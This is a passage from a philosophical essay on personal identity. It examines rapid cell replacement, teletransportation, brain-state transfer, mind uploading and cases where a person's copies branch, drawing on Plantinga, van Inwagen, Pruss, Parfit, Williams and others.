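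This is less clear for single molecules. Much of what a molecule does in a body is attract and repel neighbours less than a nanometre away, and chemical bonds vibrate in less than a trillionth of a second. If a new molecule only has to settle in among its neighbours, a microsecond is long enough. God could then replace all of Ruth's molecules one after another in that time and leave every cell working, even though replacing whole cells at the same speed would kill her. Someone could object that a molecule becomes part of an organism only by taking part in something slower, such as digestion or the firing of a nerve. Van Inwagen doesn't discuss this, but he accepts that a sufficiently rapid exchange of elementary particles would also destroy a body.

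Anyone who proposes a criterion of survival has to choose between these measures, but Plantinga doesn't, because his argument requires only that *some* replacement be fast enough.

### The version with two hemispheres

Plantinga also describes replacing large parts of the body, and notes that surgeons already transplant organs and fit artificial limbs. For the brain, he supposes that one hemisphere of Ruth's brain does all the work while the other lies dormant. At midnight, the active hemisphere passes its information to the dormant one through the corpus callosum, the band of fibres between them, and they exchange roles. Just before midnight, God replaces the dormant hemisphere with a duplicate. After the duplicate receives the information and takes over, God replaces the hemisphere that has just gone dormant.

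In van Inwagen's timetable, God replaces the legs, arms, torso, neck and the rest of the head during the first 700 nanoseconds, and the dormant hemisphere at 800. Copying the information takes the next 100 nanoseconds, and God replaces the other original hemisphere at 1,000. This all happens during the twelve seconds the person spends reading a four-panel comic strip.

In *Dualism*, Peoples objects that Ruth's brain never disappears. The old left hemisphere works alongside the new right one, which then works alongside a new left one, so something always links the brain to its immediate predecessor. The new hemisphere must also have the right connections to receive the information, and Peoples thinks a hemisphere with those connections has already joined the brain. A reader of his blog replied that information can pass between things that aren't parts of one brain, as it would if two people's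 brains communicated by radio.

The reader is right that receiving information is not enough, but the new hemisphere also runs the body and does everything else a brain does. Plantinga himself holds that a thing becomes part of an organism by playing its causal role, so it is hard to see what this hemisphere still lacks, except perhaps a blood supply. That lack would hardly matter to a materialist who thinks a person is whatever does her thinking.

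The timetable is also too short for real nerve signals. In 100 nanoseconds, a fast signal travels a hundredth of a millimetre, about the width of a cell. The story therefore requires signals thousands of times faster than real ones, and these would presumably speed up assimilation too. The version with cells avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on any new part taking control before the old ones have gone.

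### The battle and the moment without a body

One of the objections Plantinga considers is that bodies seem to survive being "beamed up" in *Star Trek*. He answers that the transporter sends the body's own matter, perhaps after turning it into energy, whereas in his own example God annihilates the matter.

A more interesting objection is that a person might be an event and not an object. A commander who needs 1,000 soldiers in the field at all times might spread the risk by having each soldier fight for thirty seconds before another instantly takes his place. If the battle lasts from Monday morning to Tuesday night, it involves several million soldiers, but it is one battle, and it would still be one if the commander rotated them faster. If Ruth is an event of this kind, or exists exactly as long as the event that is her life, it seems she could survive replacement at any speed.

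Plantinga replies that separate events readily combine into a longer one. If he stands in a corner for an hour and someone else then stands there for an hour, the two stays make up a two-hour event, but no object stood there for both hours. Likewise, some event will span any replacement of Ruth's cells. It doesn't follow that this event is *her* life, or that her life could have lasted through the replacement.

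Plantinga also argues that a person could have existed without the event that is her life. He was over seventy when he wrote, but he might have been killed by a truck at six months. The event that was in fact his life could not have lasted only six months, any more than the American Civil War could have lasted ten minutes. So he could have existed without that event, and therefore isn't identical to it. This argument depends on a strict view of how much shorter an event could have been. People say that a meeting would have been shorter if the chairman had stayed at home, and they seem to mean that very meeting. If a life could also have been much shorter, this argument fails, but the point about the two stays in the corner does not depend on it.

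The remaining objection is that Ruth has no body at all after the last old cell has gone and before the first new cell has joined, so it is unclear what supports her reading at that moment. Plantinga answers that he needs only the *possibility* of consciousness without physical support, even if the laws of nature rule it out. He adds that he doesn't need even that, because the new neurons could already be doing whatever supports consciousness before they belong to a body.

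The second answer seems to weaken his argument. If the new neurons already work together well enough to sustain a train of thought, a materialist can say that they make up a brain, and that Ruth has survived because her brain has. If they don't yet work together, nothing physical sustains her reading, and only someone who already doubts materialism will be confident that it continues.

### Van Inwagen's reply

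Van Inwagen agrees that the replacement would destroy his body. Since he holds that people are living organisms, he concludes that it would destroy him too. He would expect his consciousness to end as abruptly as if a hydrogen bomb had vaporised him. He says he would not give up any pleasure or money to undergo the replacement instead of the bomb.

The man who finished the comic strip would believe that he had read all four panels, but he would be wrong, because he did not exist when the reading began. Van Inwagen suspects that even this is too much to grant, because on some theories of meaning, a speaker's words get their meaning partly from his history, so a man created a moment ago might not understand any language.

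Plantinga gives no explicit argument that he would survive, so van Inwagen supplies one. The argument is that a single episode of consciousness fills the twelve seconds and must belong to a single person. The person at the start of the strip is van Inwagen, so he must also be there at the end. Van Inwagen grants that the conclusion follows but sees no reason to believe that there is a single episode. He argues that we can't use a continuing consciousness to show that the thinker survives, because we must first find out whether one thinker continues in order to find out whether one consciousness does.

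This reply seems right. A microsecond is one twelve-millionth of the twelve seconds, so nobody would notice if consciousness stopped for that long. A newly created reader would also seem to remember the earlier panels, so the reading would seem uninterrupted either way.

Van Inwagen says that it is Plantinga's job to convince him that he would survive, and that nothing in the story does. He doesn't claim to have shown that he would die. Plantinga accepts that intuitions of possibility are fallible, since it is easy to mistake failing to see that something is impossible for seeing that it is possible. Wierenga, himself a dualist, concludes that the argument is not compelling, because a reasonable person could consider its first premise and fail to see that it is true.

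Wierenga also mentions a reply for those who believe in temporal parts. They can say that the body at each stage of the replacement continues the one before it better than anything else does, so all the stages belong to one body, which survives. Anyone who combined this with van Inwagen's belief that the person dies would also conclude, like Plantinga, that Ruth is not her body, but because her body could outlast her rather than because she could outlast it.

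### Pruss's cell-by-cell version

Pruss (2017) gives a related argument in *Rapid cell replacement*. If a cell in someone's body vanishes and another exactly like it appears in its place quickly enough, her life and train of thought continue. Now suppose that this happens to each of her cells in turn, all in less than the blink of an eye, and that a coincidental quantum fluctuation produces each new cell. If no single replacement interrupts her life, it seems that billions in succession don't either. But a materialist should say that the resulting person has too little causal connection to the original to be her. Materialism would then conflict with the very plausible claim that rapidly replacing one cell doesn't interrupt a person's life.

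Pruss then explains why the argument fails. The claim is false of a newly fertilised egg, which dies if it loses its only cell, so we must restrict it to bodies with many cells. A replacement cell also has to become causally intertwined with the rest of the body before it counts as a part. If the replacements come too fast for this, the body loses cells until it no longer has many, and the claim stops applying. If the process had stopped early, the new cells would soon have joined the old ones and the body would have recovered.

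This makes the case different from Parfit's range of operations, in which it was hard to see how one extra cell could matter. Here the effect of replacing a cell depends on how many other new cells have not yet become part of the body, so a replacement that would be harmless by itself is dangerous when it comes at the end of a rapid series.

Pruss thinks the materialist has no problem if the replacement is slow enough for each new cell to join the body before too many others are lost. The resulting person then has a sufficient causal connection to the original, even though every new cell came into existence by chance.

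That is plausible for the life of an organism, because the existing body feeds each new cell and directs what it does next. It is less clear for memory. A new neuron, like the replicas that Parfit's surgeon inserts, gets structure from the rest of the brain only by working alongside it. If the replacement took a day, nearly all the fine structure that stores the person's memories might therefore come from chance. Someone who thinks survival requires memories with the right sort of cause may have to say the person does not survive.

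### Bailey's amoeba

If something is part of an organism because it plays the right causal role, what it is made of may not matter. In *You could be immaterial (or not)*, Bailey imagines an amoeba called Anima. God annihilates one of her atoms and tells an angel to interact with the other atoms just as the missing one would have. Over many months, God replaces the rest in the same way. Anima still looks and squirms as before, but her smallest parts are now immaterial. Bailey concludes that Anima has survived and become wholly immaterial.

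The philosopher J. P. Moreland objects that it is unintelligible for one thing to exist at two times with no parts in common. Bailey answers with a comparison to the chain of custody for evidence. A bloody knife can pass through the hands of several police officers between the crime scene and the court, provided each transfer follows the rules. In the same way, Anima keeps all but one of her parts at each step, even though she keeps none from beginning to end. Replacing all her parts at once would break the chain, and Bailey accepts that this would replace Anima herself.

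Bailey uses the case against a different argument for dualism, which holds that people could exist without being material but material things could not. It doesn't refute Plantinga's argument, because Bailey's angels join slowly, while Plantinga's cells have no time to do so. Other writers also tie survival to the pace or manner of the change. Swinburne, in *Dualism Intact*, allows that a full-grown oak is the same tree as the sapling even if no original atom remains, but only because the replacement was gradual. Liao (2009), in *Twinning, Inorganic Replacement, and the Organism View*, argues against the animalist Eric Olson that animalism is compatible with surviving inorganic replacement.

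The overlap of parts between successive stages can't by itself explain why a person survives slow replacement but not fast replacement. If God replaces Ruth's cells at a steady rate over a microsecond, only a thousandth of them change in any nanosecond, and the rest remain. Speeding up the changes doesn't remove any of the stages in between, so successive stages overlap as much as they would if the replacement took a year.

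On this account, gradual replacement preserves a body because the existing cells and the new ones have time to act on each other. Over a year, the existing cells interact with each new cell before they are themselves replaced, but in a microsecond this hardly happens.

### How much causal contact is enough

The account doesn't specify how much of this interaction a new part needs. In a comment on his own post, Pruss considers a replacement hemisphere. The brain would presumably incorporate it from the joint outwards, which must take at least a quarter of a nanosecond because no influence travels faster than light. He thinks it probably takes longer, since a part needs significant causal back-and-forth with the rest of the brain, and brain signals are much slower than light. He leaves it to the materialist to say how much is enough.

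It is also unclear which cells have to take part in the causal process that keeps a body in existence. Even in the microsecond replacement, the old cells exert electrical forces on their new neighbours, which then act on the cells that arrive after them. Some influence therefore runs from the original body to the final one, through cells that never had time to become part of the original. Anyone who says that the body dies must explain why this influence is too slight, or of the wrong kind, to preserve the body.

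Pruss suggests that some dualists can avoid the problem. On one traditional view, the soul gives the body its form, and a cell belongs to the body when it stands in the right relation to the soul, regardless of how much it has interacted with other cells. There could then be an exact moment when each cell joins the body, though examining the cell would not reveal it. Pruss thinks materialists who believe that they themselves exist have to accept that existence can be vague. In one case, all of Ruth's cells are replaced in the time it takes her to blink. If assimilation depends on nerve signals, about 94 percent of her cells belong to her body at every moment. If it depends on blood circulation, none of them do by the time she opens her eyes.

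## Teletransportation: a causal link without a continuous path

A human body sat in Ruth's chair the whole time God was replacing her cells, but in teletransportation no body travels from where a person disappears to where someone just like her appears. Parfit imagines a traveller who presses a green button on Earth. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. The recording takes three minutes to reach Mars by radio, and a machine there builds an exactly similar brain and body out of new matter. The man who wakes up on Mars still has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave.

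Suppose Ruth makes the trip to Mars and the machine builds only one replica. None of her matter reaches Mars, but the replica's states depend on hers, as they did when a machine rebuilt her on the spot from a scan. The radio signal follows an unbroken path, but Swartz's criterion requires a thing of the same kind at every point, and a signal isn't a human being. Parfit's statement of the standard criterion for physical objects adds a causal requirement that, at each point on its path, a billiard ball must exist partly because it existed at the point just before. If Ruth survives, people at least can persist without meeting the standard criterion.

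### Things that vanish and reappear

Around 1960, Graham Nerlich argued that nothing can exist, cease to exist and then exist again. Suppose an object A ceases to exist and an exactly similar object B begins to exist later. Someone who says that B is A can point only to their similarity, so "identical" would mean only "exactly similar".

Langtry (1975), in *Similarity, continuity and survival*, answers that a condition can guarantee identity without meaning the same as identity. If two whole numbers greater than 5 and less than 8 are both even or both odd, they must be the same number, because the only candidates are 6 and 7. But "both even or both odd" doesn't mean "identical". Similarly, someone could hold that if one person begins exactly as an earlier one ended, and they never exist in different places at the same time, they must be the same person.

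Nerlich also argued that if A had lasted until B appeared, someone could have set them side by side. Nothing can stand beside itself, so A and B must be two things. Langtry applies the same reasoning to an object with no gap in its history, a vase that stands on a shelf all week. The natural view is that no one could have moved Monday's vase to the table so that it stood beside Friday's vase, because they are one vase. But a believer in gaps can say the same about A and B. Nerlich's test therefore can't show whether two objects are identical, because we would need to know that already to apply it.

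This reply removes an argument against gaps, but it doesn't show that similarity is enough to preserve identity across one. The case of the demon who happens to create Ruth's duplicate suggests that it isn't. Langtry mentions a stronger condition, that the later object must also depend causally on the earlier one, and Ruth's replica meets it.

Smythe's *SpatioTemporal Continuity and Physical Object Identity* collects apparent examples of gaps in spatiotemporal continuity. An American millionaire bought London Bridge and had it taken apart and rebuilt in Arizona. A lecturer tears up his notes, throws them out of the window, then finds the pieces and tapes them together. C. B. Martin imagined a pearl from Merlin that disappears and reappears at intervals. Smythe adds an organism that vanishes. Two years later, one appears in the same spot with exactly the changes that two years of ageing would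 have produced. If we knew the laws of ageing well enough to predict all those changes, we might be justified in saying that the same organism had returned, although the laws could not guarantee it.

Smythe nevertheless concludes that a continuous path is our criterion in ordinary cases. The stones of the bridge and the pieces of paper followed continuous paths, so we need only revise the criterion to say that an object *or suitable components of it* must follow one. The components must be suitable because nobody could rebuild London Bridge from rubble. An isolated gap would make sense if other things lasted, but if everything jumped about, there would be no material objects as we know them.

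Teletransportation fails even the revised criterion, since none of Ruth's components travel to the destination. But Smythe's case rests on how people identify things in a world without replicators, and he allows that our criteria would change if objects' paths normally had gaps. A continuous path may still be only a very good sign of persistence.

### Normal, reliable and any cause

If identity consists in psychological continuity, whether Ruth survives her trip depends mainly on whether the continuity has the right kind of cause. Parfit distinguishes three versions of this psychological criterion. The Narrow version requires the normal cause, which includes the continued existence of the brain. The Wide version allows any reliable cause, and the Widest version allows any cause. The replica is Ruth on the Wide and Widest versions, but not on the Narrow one.

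The cause of an apparent memory might affect whether it is a real one. For example, a climber's companion shouts something just before a fall knocks the climber unconscious, and later tells him what it was. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but Parfit takes it as established that people never remember their last experiences before being knocked out. His apparent memory comes only from what his companion told him, so it isn't a real memory.

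A scan could copy a memory trace itself, so the radio signal need not be just a report like the companion's words, which carried no trace of the original experience. Parfit imagines surgeons copying some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. She then seems to remember lightning striking a church tower in Venice, where she has never been, and Paul confirms that he saw it. Parfit calls this a quasi-memory, which is like a memory except that the experience may have been someone else's. If this is possible, information about what an experience was like can pass through a copying procedure. But a few quasi-memories don't make Jane Paul, so they are only limited evidence about identity.

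Parfit also compares the replica's psychology with sight through artificial eyes. If artificial eyes gave a blind person the same visual experiences as natural eyes, and those experiences depended just as reliably on what was in front of her, they would be as good as sight, even if we refused to call it seeing. This supports the claim that an unusual cause can be as good as the normal one, but gives less support to the claim that the replica *is* Ruth, because nobody doubts that the person with the artificial eyes is the person who went blind.

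People who think that physical continuity matters usually care more about the brain than the liver, and Parfit thinks the only good reason for this is that the brain carries a person's psychology. If so, an exact duplicate that carried it equally well should be good enough. He concludes that Ruth's relation to her replica contains what matters in survival, although he admits that he might still be afraid to press the button. Someone who thinks that a person is a brain, or an organism, would give a different reason for caring about the brain.

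The Wide version requires the copying process to be reliable. Pruss (2007) imagines a Dr. Black who is in the room and was very likely to hijack the copying, but gets distracted and does nothing. His presence makes the procedure unreliable, so on this version the subject's survival depends on a bystander who did nothing. Pruss takes this as a reason to reject psychological theories altogether, but a defender of these theories could instead drop the reliability requirement.

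The phrase "any cause" in the Widest version is ambiguous. *The Diachronic Self* (2014) distinguishes cases in which the earlier person plays a crucial role, however indirect or unreliable, from cases in which she plays none, and accepts survival only in the first kind. A civilisation that reconstructed the dead from surviving traces and other people's memories of them might therefore bring them back, but a duplicate that arose by chance would be someone else. On this view, Ruth clearly survives the trip to Mars.

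In the first edition of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit preferred the wider versions to the Narrow one. According to Sauchelli, he withdrew his support for the Wide version in a 1985 note, and in the 1987 edition he wrote that we need not decide between the versions. This fits his view that identity isn't what matters, but it doesn't settle whether Ruth reaches Mars.

### Shoemaker's brain-state transfer

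Sydney Shoemaker argued that people could survive a similar procedure. His machine records the entire state of a donor's brain and imposes it on another brain, destroying the donor's. *Personal identity and the radiation argument* (Olson, 2001) describes Shoemaker's society of people whose health suffers from high radiation. They keep duplicate bodies with blank brains in lead vaults and use the machine to move into them. After a "body-change", the person who wakes up keeps the donor's property and spouse and takes responsibility for the donor's actions. Everyone understands the machine, and nobody thinks it moves a soul.

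Shoemaker claimed that these people are not mistaken about any matter of fact when they say they survive. He also claimed that they mean what we mean by "person", because they apply the word to the same beings and connect it with responsibility and ownership as we do. If both claims are true, we could survive the procedure too.

Olson replies that whether someone survives is a matter of fact, so an entire society could be wrong about it. He imagines a society of Conservatives who have the same machine but regard using it as a considerate form of suicide, because it leaves behind someone willing and able to look after the dead person's affairs. They give the new person a new name, and he doesn't inherit the dead person's debts or marriage. The Conservatives understand the machine equally well and use "person" for the same beings, so Shoemaker's reasoning would show that they are right too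 and that we could not survive the procedure.

A defender could say that the Conservatives are harder to imagine, because a child who came out of the machine would have to accept that all her memories were of someone else's life. Olson grants that this may have some force, but what we find easy to imagine is weak evidence about what could happen. His objection seems to defeat the argument from the society's customs.

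Olson (2002) examines a deeper argument of Shoemaker's in *What does functionalism tell us about personal identity?*. Functionalism is the theory that the nature of a mental state consists in its typical causes and effects. Hunger, for example, tends to make someone eat if she believes there is food in front of her. The belief and the eating have to be *hers*, since Ruth's hunger doesn't combine with a stranger's beliefs to make the stranger eat. Shoemaker concludes that if Ruth's present states produce later states in the appropriate way, whoever has those later states must be Ruth. On his view, if Ruth decides to phone her sister and then presses the button, and her decision leads the woman on Mars to make the call, the woman on Mars is Ruth.

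Shoemaker's argument seems to prove too much, because it implies that no organism can have mental states. A human organism doesn't go wherever its mental states have their effects. If surgeons moved Ruth's cerebrum into another head, they would move an organ from one animal to another. As Olson points out, the animal in Ruth's chair has the same brain, surroundings and education as Ruth, so it is hard to see what would stop it from thinking.

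It is also unclear whether the machine produces mental states in the appropriate way. *Functionalism and personal identity* accepts that, under functionalism, a suitable kind of continuity is enough for survival, but holds that brain-state transfer may not preserve that continuity. One possible reason for doubt is that a decision normally leads to an action without a machine recording the decision and recreating it elsewhere.

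### A monument rebuilt from a scan

Many people object that all these machines use a blueprint to produce only a replica, like a chair that a joiner rebuilds from measurements. Sauchelli notes about teletransportation that a causal connection between two bodies doesn't imply that they are identical.

In *Beaming Bodies*, Hanley (2024) rejects this objection even for chairs. Most philosophers who think people survive teletransportation think their bodies do not. Hanley argues that people, bodies and other composite objects all persist through the same relation, which he calls the L-relation after David Lewis. Lewis required each of a person's mental states to resemble the states just before it and to depend on them through lawful causation. Hanley extends this requirement to material objects and holds that the dependence can pass through a signal.

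Suppose a machine scans the Washington Monument, vaporises it, and later builds a single replica on the same spot. In a 1985 volume on Plantinga's work, Carl Ginet asked why there couldn't be a kind of object that survives this. He defined a "monewment" as a commemorative object, like a monument, except that it continues to exist if all its matter is destroyed at once and someone replaces it with similar matter to go on commemorating the same thing. Plantinga answered that he didn't believe in monewments, and that nobody could bring them into existence by defining a word.

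Hanley replies that many philosophers think any collection of things makes up a further thing. They can believe that the old stones and the new ones make up an object without anyone having to define it into existence. They also don't have to say that a monument and a monewment stand on the same spot, because they can say that monuments *are* monewments and that Plantinga is wrong about what monuments can survive. The disagreement is over whether similarity based on causal dependence can ever be enough for a monument to persist, and Ginet's definition doesn't settle that.

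Hanley looked for an explicit argument that material objects need a continuous path and found none. The most promising implicit argument is that causes act only on what is next to them, so causal continuity requires a path. But the signal between the two machines provides such a path, and it doesn't follow that a monument must exist at every point along it. Hanley also notes that something like Swartz's regress of parts arises if matter can be divided without end.

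### Alice in a time loop

Hanley's main argument assumes that information could travel into the past. Alice first appears in 2050, when a machine builds her from a scan. She lives normally until 2060, when another machine scans and vaporises her. A computer alters the new scan to make her body younger and sends it back to 2050, where the first machine builds her from it. By coincidence, the alteration exactly undoes ten years of change, so Alice's whole existence is a loop.

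Hanley's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The body in the scanner in 2060 is the body that appeared in 2050, because ten years of ordinary life connect them.
2. Identity is symmetric, so the body that appeared in 2050 is the body in the scanner in 2060.
3. The body that appeared in 2050 is the immediate successor of the body in the scanner, produced by scanning and rebuilding.
4. So Alice's body persists through scanning and rebuilding.

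If a body can persist through a procedure that makes it ten years younger, it should also persist through ordinary teletransportation, which changes it less. At every moment, Alice's body is just like a possible human body, so Hanley concludes that our bodies could persist too. He extends the conclusion to watches and monuments. After Islamic State destroyed the Monumental Arch at Palmyra in 2015, the Institute for Digital Archaeology produced a replica, and the institute's founder said that the original Palmyra was beyond recovery. Hanley thinks that recovering such an arch is possible in principle.

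Hanley considers the objection that the ten ordinary years make the two bodies one, and that the scan contributes nothing. He replies that an unbroken path through the 2050s joins the two bodies, and that a path joins its ends in both directions. To say that the scan interrupts Alice's existence, the objector must appeal to a relation that runs only forwards through her life. But identity isn't one-way, and if the relation runs in both directions, the path is again uninterrupted. He compares the loop to a rope whose ends are joined only by its steel core, so that someone who looked only at the hemp would think the rope was broken.

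This reply doesn't seem to answer the objection. The objector can agree that a symmetric relation, the path through the 2050s, makes the two bodies identical, and deny only that the scan helps to make them identical.

Suppose the signal of 2060 never arrives, and particles come together by chance in 2050 to form Alice's body. She lives for ten years and dies in the scanner. The first two steps of the argument are still true. Similar steps are true of anyone, since the woman who dies at eighty is the baby who was born, and the baby is the woman, but nobody would conclude that she survives her death. The only difference in Hanley's loop is that the scan causes the body of 2050 to exist. To conclude that Alice's body persists through the scan, we must already accept that this kind of causation can preserve a body, so the argument begs the question.

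If such loops are possible, this one does refute the version of the blueprint objection which says that what a replicator builds is never the thing that was scanned, because the replica of 2050 is the woman scanned in 2060. Opponents of teletransportation should instead say that scanning and rebuilding never *makes* the replica and the scanned thing the same. Ruth's case then remains open, because no period of ordinary life leads from her replica back to her.

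### The distance at which identity could be lost

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, defend copying as a method of mind uploading, the proposed transfer of a person's mind from her brain to an artificial one. Many people think Ruth would survive if tiny devices gradually replaced her neurons in place, but not if technicians froze, sliced and scanned her brain and built an artificial one from the data. Wiley and Koene stipulate that both procedures produce the same artificial brain, atom for atom, and argue that she must survive both or neither.

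In an intermediate case, devices settle beside all of a person's neurons, learn what each one does, and take over together at the flip of a switch. This moves the brain's functions, just as scanning and copying does, though it may seem safer because nothing has to cross a room. A device can't occupy the same space as the neuron it replaces, so their centres are about 10 to 100 microns apart. The neuron's work stops in one place and continues in another without passing through the space between.

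If a shift of microns preserves identity and a shift of metres destroys it, identity must be lost at some distance in between. If the limit is sharp, moving the artificial brain very slightly further away would turn its owner into someone else. If it is gradual, exactly similar brains would contain different mixtures of two people, perhaps 80 percent Ruth at one distance and 30 percent at another. Wiley and Koene ask what it could mean to create only a fraction of a new person. They also suspect that such small shifts seem safe because people can't see them, and that much larger or smaller creatures would put the limit elsewhere.

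This resembles the paradox of the heap, but Wiley and Koene note that the two sides here disagree about whether the ends of the range differ at all. In the heap paradox, everyone agrees that a large mound of sand is a heap and a single grain isn't.

They also cite a calculation that all the micron shifts in a brain add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. With 86 billion neurons, the total would be between 860 and 8,600 kilometres. It isn't clear why the total should matter. If fifty thousand spectators each move half a metre along their benches, nobody has travelled 25 kilometres. Even without this sum, the argument strongly supports the claim that distance alone can't determine whether Ruth survives.

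### Working alongside the old parts

A critic of copying can accept this and say that the procedures differ in causal integration, the extent to which new parts work with the old ones before the old ones are removed. Gradual replacement resembles Parfit's alternating operations, in which each new part joins a working brain, whereas an artificial brain built from a scan of a frozen one never exchanges signals with the original. Smythe makes a related point about whole bodies, which need time to adjust to a transplanted heart because the parts of a living body must keep a certain organic unity.

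To separate integration from distance, we can imagine surgeons gradually replacing Ruth's neurons with devices across the room, each connected to the remaining neurons by radio. Radio crosses three metres in a hundred-millionth of a second, while signals in the brain take thousandths of a second, so the devices and neurons could work together as if they were in one skull. If the devices were on Mars, each reply would arrive at least six minutes late, and the brain could not work. Distance matters here because it delays signals, so the limit on how far away the devices can be is blurred but not arbitrary.

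| Procedure | How far functions move | Do new parts work alongside old ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual replacement in place | Microns | Yes |
| Gradual replacement across a room, by radio | Metres | Yes |
| Replacement in place at the flip of a switch | Microns | No, though they observe them first |
| Scanning a frozen brain and building another | Metres or more | No |
| Teletransportation to Mars | Millions of kilometres | No |

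The critic can therefore agree that flipping the switch is no better than copying, but deny that either is as good as gradual replacement. An animalist might reject even the first claim, because the switch leaves the rest of Ruth's living body in place.

Wiley and Koene also argue that any limit on the rate of replacement would be arbitrary, and that since the resulting brain is the same at every rate, it is simpler to suppose that the rate makes no difference. They add that even "gradual" replacement would be fast, because finishing in 100 days means replacing 10,000 neurons a second. But assimilation time is a reason to think that the rate matters. If each device took a second to start working with its neighbours, replacement over 100 days would leave only about one part in nine million not yet working with its neighbours at any moment, while replacing everything at once would leave every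 part in that state for a second.

Wiley and Koene set aside the question of whether fast replacement would damage the brain's functions, because the opponents they have in mind grant that every procedure works perfectly. But integration concerns how the new brain came to have its functions, so a perfect result doesn't show that integration took place. Their appeal to identical results would also apply to a brain assembled by chance, and few people would accept that such a brain must be Ruth's.

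They could accept it by treating a person as a pattern of information. Wiley and Koene compare a mind to a book, which remains the same book when someone destroys one copy and prints another. The comparison explains how Ruth could reach Mars without a continuous path. But a book can also have many copies at once, and it is much harder to believe that one person could.

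## When the original survives or two copies are made

A machine that builds a person from a record can make two copies, or make one while the original is still alive. Parfit continues his traveller's story with a new scanner that leaves the body intact. The traveller presses the button and complains that nothing has happened. An attendant tells him that the machine is working and that in an hour he can talk to himself on Mars over the intercom. The traveller then learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within days. Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case.

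Suppose this happens to Ruth. In a second case, the scanner destroys her as before, but machines on Mars and the Moon each receive the signal and build a replica. If we ignore the physical limits on copying quantum states, the two replicas are equally good.

### Why both successors can't be Ruth

The second case refutes the claim that an accurate copy made from a record of Ruth must be Ruth:

1. If the claim is true, the woman on Mars is Ruth, and the woman on the Moon is Ruth.
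2. Identity is symmetric, so Ruth is the woman on the Moon.
3. Identity is transitive, so the woman on Mars is the woman on the Moon.
4. But they are two women. One can pinch herself without the other feeling it, and one can die decades before the other.

The Branch-Line Case leads to the same contradiction if the woman who walks out of the scanner is also Ruth, as she certainly seems to be.

One could reject the fourth step and say that Ruth now has two bodies and a divided mind. Parfit rejected this description, as well as the idea that the two women together make up Ruth, the way three crowns make up the Pope's crown. Giving up transitivity would also block the argument, but Sider notes that few philosophers have responded to puzzles about identity this way.

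The argument shows that a causal link through a record is not sufficient for identity. It leaves open whether Ruth survives when there is only one replica and the original is gone.

### Two men who both seem to be Guy Fawkes

Bernard Williams had already argued, in a paper of 1956–57, that a lone successor has no better claim to be the original person. In *Personal Identity*, Noonan (2003) recounts Williams's example of a man called Charles, who turns up in the twentieth century with apparent memories of the life of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. Everything historians can check is right, and some of what they can't check would explain facts that had puzzled them. This makes it tempting to say that Fawkes has come back to life.

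Bernard Williams imagined a man named Charles who wakes up with what seem to be Guy Fawkes's memories. The same thing could happen at the same time to Charles's brother Robert. The brothers can't both be Fawkes, and neither has the better claim, so neither of them is. Williams argued that Charles isn't Fawkes even if it happens only to him, because Robert's absence makes no difference to how Charles is related to Fawkes.

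The last step relies on the only x and y principle, that whether x is identical to y cannot depend on whether a third thing exists. This principle turns the case of two replicas into an argument that no one survives teletransportation, even when only one replica is made. If the woman on Mars isn't Ruth when the machine on the Moon works, she isn't Ruth when it breaks down, because the breakdown doesn't affect her or her relation to Ruth.

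A believer in psychological continuity could answer that Charles only seems to remember, since nothing in the story connects him causally with Fawkes. This answer doesn't work for the replicas, because the scanner causally connects both of them to Ruth.

### Amoebae and brains that divide

Williams meant his argument to count against psychological criteria of identity and in favour of bodily ones. In 1973 he granted that a body might split like an amoeba, but he thought bodily continuity still had an advantage. Anyone who traces either new amoeba back through time will come to the split, so having come from a split is "a genuine difference in the history" of that amoeba. By contrast, someone could trace the replica on Mars back through the signal to the scanner without learning about the Moon.

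This advantage disappears if something can survive the loss of half of itself. Baber (2015), in *Occasional Identity or Occasional Reference?*, imagines an amoeba that loses half its cytoplasm, grows back to normal size and ends up on a microscope slide. It seems to have survived. If the lost half also recovers and lives in a pond, it is hard to say that the amoeba on the slide is no longer the original, because its own history could be exactly the same whether or not the other half recovered.

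Noonan makes a similar argument about brains. Surgeons sometimes remove one hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy, and the patient survives. Suppose surgeons destroy one half of Ruth's brain and transplant the other into a new body, along with her memories and character. Someone who thinks that people go where their brains go should say that Ruth has survived. If the surgeons instead transplant the two halves into different bodies, each recipient has the same kind of history as the single recipient had. Williams doubted that people go where their brains go, so he could resist this example. Baber's example, in which the whole body divides, is harder for him to resist.

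Swartz's criterion of identity, which requires an unbroken path of similar things of one kind, faces the same difficulty. Read strictly, it implies that neither new amoeba is the original, because each has only half the matter that was there a moment earlier. But it also implies that an amoeba doesn't survive suddenly losing half its cytoplasm, even if it recovers. If we relax the similarity requirement enough for that amoeba to survive, both products of a division meet it too.

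One division of a body is enough to produce the contradiction, even though a record can produce any number of replicas and a body can divide only so many times before the pieces are too small to live. Noonan concludes that Williams's argument threatens every criterion of personal identity, including the bodily ones it was meant to support.

### Requiring that there be no rival

A common response is to add a non-branching clause. On this view, a later person is Ruth if and only if she is continuous with Ruth in the right way and nobody else at that time is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the clause isn't circular, because we can count the people who exist at one time without knowing who any of them used to be.

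The clause removes the contradiction, since neither replica is Ruth when there are two. But it makes her survival depend on events that seem to have nothing to do with her. If surgeons are about to transplant both halves of her brain, Ruth can save her life by persuading someone to destroy one half. If the scanner has sent her record to both Mars and the Moon, she survives only if one of the two receiving machines fails.

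The consequences are stranger if the original is still alive. If copying from a record counts as the right kind of continuity, the woman who walked out of the scanner and the woman on Mars are rival candidates for being Ruth, so Ruth ceases to exist when the replica appears. She might be chatting to the attendant at the time, and a different person with the same body would then finish her sentence, even though nothing had touched her.

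It isn't clear when Ruth's life would end. According to the theory of relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which moment on Earth is simultaneous with an event on Mars. If light takes three minutes to travel between the planets, they could place the end of her life at moments almost six minutes apart.

Pruss (2018), in *Causation and memory theories of personal identity*, describes a surgeon who backs up an unconscious patient's brain to a hard drive. A thief steals the drive and a blank, laboratory-grown brain, then restores the data into that brain. On a non-branching memory theory, the patient no longer exists, because two people now continue her mental life. The theory therefore implies that the thief killed her without any causal contact with her, which Pruss considers absurd.

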